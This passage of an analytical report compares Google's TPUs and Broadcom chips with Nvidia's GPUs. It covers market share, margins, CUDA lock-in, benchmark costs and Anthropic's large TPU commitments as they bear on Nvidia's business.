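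TPU shipments have grown quickly since then, but probably no faster than the market. Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, roughly twice Google's total from nine months earlier. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the doubling time for all AI chips sold is also nine months. If the market kept growing at that rate, TPUs made up about 22% of it in both quarters. Nearly all of the growth in TPU shipments came in the third quarter, so their share may have dipped in the spring and then recovered.

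Investors often hear forecasts of a much steeper fall. *Nvidia Fiscal Q2* (Kindig, 2026) cites industry researchers who expect Nvidia's share of the accelerator market to drop from roughly 90% to around 70% by the end of 2026. Measured by computing power, Nvidia's share was probably already near or below 70% at the end of 2025. The researchers may be measuring revenue, but then their forecast looks too pessimistic, because Nvidia still earns 83% of the combined revenue of Nvidia and Broadcom. Including AMD and other chipmakers would lower that figure, though they are much smaller.

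### Prices

Nvidia can evidently still charge high prices. Its gross margin was 74.8% in the latest quarter, up from 73.4% a year earlier. Broadcom's chip division has a gross margin of about 67%.

Nvidia forecast a lower gross margin for the next quarter, 71 to 72%, which is the first sign in these figures of pressure on its prices or costs. At the middle of that range, gross profit would be about $6.6 billion a week, about the same as in the latest quarter even though sales would be higher. Expensive memory and the first production runs of Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest chip system, could explain the drop as easily as discounts could. One quarter's forecast is not enough to distinguish these causes, but if the margin stayed near 70% after Vera Rubin had matured, that would be good evidence that large customers were bargaining harder.

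### Why most buyers stay

Most AI developers write their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its GPUs. They have years of working CUDA code, and engineers who know CUDA are easier to find than engineers who know TPUs. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts how often open AI research cites particular chips. It projects 49,339 citations for 2026, with 44,715 of them (about 91%) for Nvidia's chips. That share has hardly changed in a year. Leading AI companies publish little about their hardware, so the count mainly reflects which chips everyone else uses.

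When a new AI model comes out, the developers of vLLM and SGLang, the two main open-source programs for serving models, concentrate on Nvidia's chips, according to *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026). A company can therefore often run a new open model on Nvidia's chips the same day, but may have to wait to run it on a TPU.

Google is trying to shorten this wait with TorchTPU, which lets developers use a TPU directly from PyTorch, the most popular framework for writing AI models. The previous method, which translated PyTorch code into Google's own framework, JAX, caused many problems. TorchTPU was in private testing in September, and Google planned to release its code in October. Engineers will still need to write or adapt the most heavily used routines for the TPU by hand.

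Some models are also a poor fit for the TPU, whatever software they use. The TPU multiplies numbers in a grid 256 units wide, and if one of a model's tables is narrower, the chip fills the rest of the grid with zeros. Meta's Llama 3 8B has a width of 128 in part of its attention mechanism, which relates each word to the others, so that step can use at most half of the grid. OpenAI's gpt-oss has a width of 64 and can use only a quarter. A GPU works in smaller blocks and loses almost nothing on either model. According to Ibarra and colleagues, adapting a model that fits the grid takes weeks, but one that doesn't fit needs new low-level code before it can match a GPU.

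This problem is small for Anthropic because it can design Claude with dimensions that fit the TPU, while a company that runs other developers' models has to work with the dimensions those developers chose.

Nvidia's chips are also available almost everywhere. Vera Rubin systems are already shipping to the cloud companies CoreWeave and Nebius and to the cloud divisions of Google, Microsoft and Oracle. A customer unhappy with one provider can move to another without rewriting its programs. Someone who rents a TPU depends much more on Google.

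Supply may matter most to a buyer who needs chips soon. secwatch.observer reports that Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, about three times what Broadcom had committed to buy in May. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and interim chief executive, said the company's supply agreements run to the end of the decade. Large cloud companies also got Vera Rubin into production in about a month, half the time the previous system took. Kerravala argues that these layers of "systems, software and supply chain" protect Nvidia more than the chip itself does. His argument fits the evidence, since a rival with an equally good chip would still need memory, packaging and customers with suitable software.

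### Why the largest buyers leave

Switching away from Nvidia has a large fixed cost, because a company needs about as many specialist engineers to use ten thousand TPUs as to use a million. If TPUs cut computing costs by 30%, a company that spends $10 million a year on computing would save $3 million, enough to pay for only a few specialists, while one that spends $10 billion would save $3 billion.

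The few companies best able to pay for a chip of their own are also Nvidia's biggest customers, and together they buy most AI chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google owned the most, mainly because of its TPUs.

Limited electricity is another reason for Nvidia's customers to switch to other chips. When a building's grid connection limits its computing, a chip that does 20% more work per watt lets the owner sell 20% more computing from the same site. A large developer can also have a chip designed around its own models, as OpenAI has done with Broadcom, and leave out features that only other customers need.

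### Measured comparisons with Blackwell

The best independent comparison of TPUs and Nvidia's chips is a test that Ibarra and colleagues published in September 2026 for the research firm SemiAnalysis. They compared the Ironwood TPU with Nvidia's B200 and B300 GPUs, which belong to Blackwell, the generation before Vera Rubin. All three chips served Qwen3.5 397B, an open Chinese model, using 8-bit numbers. Each request had about 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of input and 1,000 of output.

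| | Ironwood | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second per chip, at 20 per second for each user | 9,364 | 8,903 | 8,925 |
| Average wait for the first token in that test | 5.4 seconds | 3.8 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| Cost per million tokens, at 100 per second for each user | $0.181 | $0.222 | $0.276 |
| Cost per million tokens, at a typical response time of 20 seconds | $0.098 | $0.106 | $0.132 |

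Ironwood did best when it served many users slowly. At 20 tokens per second for each user, it produced 50% more tokens per dollar than the B200 and 96% more than the B300. Its advantage was smaller when users needed faster answers, and the B200 was cheaper at response times of around 30 seconds.

Most of this advantage comes from SemiAnalysis's estimate of what the chips cost to buy and run. Ironwood's measured speed was only 5% higher than the B200's in its best test, and it was lower in most of the others. The results imply that an Ironwood chip bought by a large outside developer costs about $1.21 an hour, compared with $1.73 for a B200 and $2.26 for a B300. These costs come from a model that outsiders cannot fully check.

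To match Ironwood's cost per token in that test, a B200 would have to cost roughly $1.15 an hour, a third less. Cutting a product's price by a third would lower its gross margin from 75% to about 62%. Nvidia would have to cut its prices by more than that, because part of the hourly cost is electricity and buildings, which it does not control. It could afford this for a few important customers, but doing it across the whole business would seriously reduce its profits.

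An earlier cost model also favors TPUs. LongPort's *SemiAnalysis in-depth interpretation of TPU* reports SemiAnalysis's estimate that owning an Ironwood server costs Google 44% less than owning Nvidia's GB200. Anthropic also has to cover Google's and Broadcom's profits, but SemiAnalysis estimated that renting TPUs would still cost it about 30% less than buying the GB200. The two estimates come from the same firm, so one does not confirm the other.

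Nvidia does better in other conditions. Unlike Ironwood, Blackwell can calculate with 4-bit numbers, so Nvidia leads when a developer accepts the small loss of quality they bring. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, which joins 72 GPUs in a rack, also beat Ironwood by about 30% in performance per dollar at medium response times. In that test, the Nvidia system used separate groups of chips for processing prompts and generating answers, a technique called disaggregated serving. Google has used this technique for Gemini for years but had not finished the version for outside customers. SemiAnalysis expects the gap to close once Google finishes it.

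Google's engineers and their partners had also spent hundreds of hours adapting the TPU's software to this one model. A customer with a different model is unlikely to get the same result immediately. Anthropic, which has its own TPU specialists, could well do better.

The test does not cover training, which SemiAnalysis says is Anthropic's main use of TPUs, or the long sessions typical of AI agents. A coding agent such as Claude Code resends much of the same text to the model at each step, so storing and reusing earlier work matters a lot, but the requests in the test had no text in common. SemiAnalysis planned a separate benchmark for agents.

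### Vendors' claims about the newest chips

Anthropic's 2027 capacity will mostly be the 8i, which will compete with Vera Rubin rather than Blackwell. Tan told analysts in September that the 8i's performance "is comparable, if not surpasses" that of a Vera Rubin GPU, CRN reported. He didn't specify a model, number format or response time, so nobody can check the claim. SemiAnalysis also expects the 8i to be competitive with Vera Rubin, because the 8i can use 4-bit numbers and has a faster network, but it had not yet tested the chip.

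Tan was more specific about OpenAI's Jalapeño, which he said outperformed Nvidia's Grace Blackwell Ultra in latency, throughput and power use, and was comparable to Vera Rubin in running OpenAI's own models. He also said it could run leading models at half the cost of a GPU. These claims are plausible for a chip built around OpenAI's models, but they are little evidence of how it would run other companies' models. Broadcom profits from every Jalapeño chip, and no independent test has confirmed the claims.

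Nvidia isn't neutral either, and advertises Vera Rubin as the "most versatile and advanced computing platform ever built". Until someone tests the 8i and Vera Rubin on the same model, the best available evidence is the comparison with Blackwell, which favours the TPU on cost in some conditions and Nvidia in others.

### TPU sales outside Google

Ironwood is the first TPU generation that customers can buy outright as well as rent. Anthropic is by far the largest known outside customer, and Broadcom plans 16 gigawatts for it by the end of 2028. SemiAnalysis expects Anthropic to use more TPUs than Google DeepMind by 2029.

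Meta is probably the next largest TPU customer. Patel and colleagues named it as a major one in November 2025 but did not say how large. Meta has its own MTIA chips from Broadcom, so it may want TPUs only for certain work or until MTIA arrives in large numbers. OpenAI's chips should not count as TPU sales, because the business they take from Nvidia benefits Broadcom rather than Google.

The outside market for TPUs depends heavily on one customer, Anthropic, which is unusual because it employs former Google engineers and is partly owned by Google. Anthropic's success with TPUs shows that an independent company can build a leading AI business on them, which was much less clear when Google was the only large user. It is weaker evidence that an ordinary bank or software company would want to use them.

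### Whether Nvidia is losing its largest customers

Nvidia's sales figures give some support to the view that it is losing its largest buyers to custom chips. Nvidia divides its data-centre revenue between hyperscale companies, which run the largest clouds and internet services, and all other customers. Revenue from the other customers rose 195% in a year to $47.5 billion. Hyperscale revenue was $60.1 billion, up about 71% judging by the growth rates Nvidia gave. The hyperscale companies' share of data-centre revenue fell from 69% to 56%.

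One would expect this pattern if the largest companies were moving some of their work to their own chips, but they are still buying far more from Nvidia than they did a year ago. Part of the shift may also be only a change in who owns the chips, because AI developers increasingly rent them from smaller cloud companies, whose purchases Nvidia presumably counts in the second group.

Others argue that the market is growing fast enough for everyone. TokenFeed points out that the chip analyst Patrick Moorhead predicted in 2016 that TPUs would be bad for Nvidia, whose value later rose to nearly $5 trillion. Google rents out Nvidia's systems alongside TPUs and has agreed to work with Nvidia on networking for those systems. Broadcom also gains from Nvidia's sales, since customers use Broadcom's newest switch chips in clusters of GPUs.

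Both companies' AI revenue at least doubled in a year, which fits this view well, but that growth came during a shortage. When every maker can sell nearly all it produces, market shares depend largely on who has secured memory and factory capacity, and buyers take whatever chips are available. A slower market would better show what customers prefer, because they could turn down the more expensive chip. Nvidia's high margins would then give it more room to cut prices, though it would also have more profit to lose.

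Nvidia argues that it can grow quickly whatever its market share. Kindig wrote after the August results that Nvidia had shown investors they might be wrong to worry about share. The company has since raised its growth forecast, and Kress said in November that its product plans were on schedule. Jensen Huang, who had led Nvidia since its founding, resigned that month. His departure is unlikely to affect the competition for orders in 2027 and 2028, because the systems for those years are already planned. Kerravala sees more uncertainty about who will set Nvidia's direction after that.

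Nvidia's forecast is strong evidence against an immediate loss of business, but the concern about its largest customers remains. Anthropic's spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI still uses mostly Nvidia chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, but it plans to install more than 6 gigawatts of its own chips by the end of 2028. If both companies keep growing faster than other buyers and put most of their new work on custom chips, Nvidia's share will fall even if no other customer leaves.

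Any threat to Nvidia's dominance would take time to develop. Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that the leading developers used less than half of the world's AI computing power in May, though it expects Anthropic's and OpenAI's shares to grow rapidly.

### What the April deals cost Nvidia

The 3.5 gigawatts in Broadcom's April filing would be a modest loss for Nvidia even in the worst case. The hardware costs about $120 billion at the price of the June financing. If Anthropic would otherwise have spent all of that with Nvidia, the lost sales would equal 28% of Nvidia's annual data-centre revenue at the latest pace. Deliveries will probably take two years or more, so the loss would be 14% a year or less, and Nvidia's revenue is still rising.

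The Anthropic deal's share of computing power is smaller still. If shipments keep doubling every nine months, chipmakers will ship the equivalent of about 80 million H100s in 2027. Ironwood chips drawing 3.5 gigawatts would provide the equivalent of 5.8 to 7.5 million, or 7 to 9% of that total, even if they all arrived that year.

If Nvidia is selling nearly everything it can make, it could lose almost no sales for now, because other customers will buy the chips that Anthropic does not. Anthropic also remains a large user of Nvidia's chips through cloud companies. Its fee to SpaceX alone should reach about $37 billion a year, well above the average rent on the Broadcom lease. But Anthropic can leave the SpaceX contracts much sooner than the lease, so if it needs less computing, it will probably give up the rented Nvidia chips first. SpaceX has already bought those chips, so this would reduce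 Nvidia's sales only through smaller orders later.

Anthropic probably did not choose the TPUs on price and performance alone, because they came with financial support from Broadcom and Google. Nvidia also supports its sales financially, so competition between the chipmakers depends partly on which offers better credit.

The deals matter to Nvidia mostly as an example to other large buyers. A leading AI developer has committed more than $100 billion to a competing chip and expects to run much of its business on it. Meta or Microsoft can now point to that when negotiating with Nvidia, even if they never order a TPU. Any discounts they win would reduce Nvidia's margin well before its sales fell.
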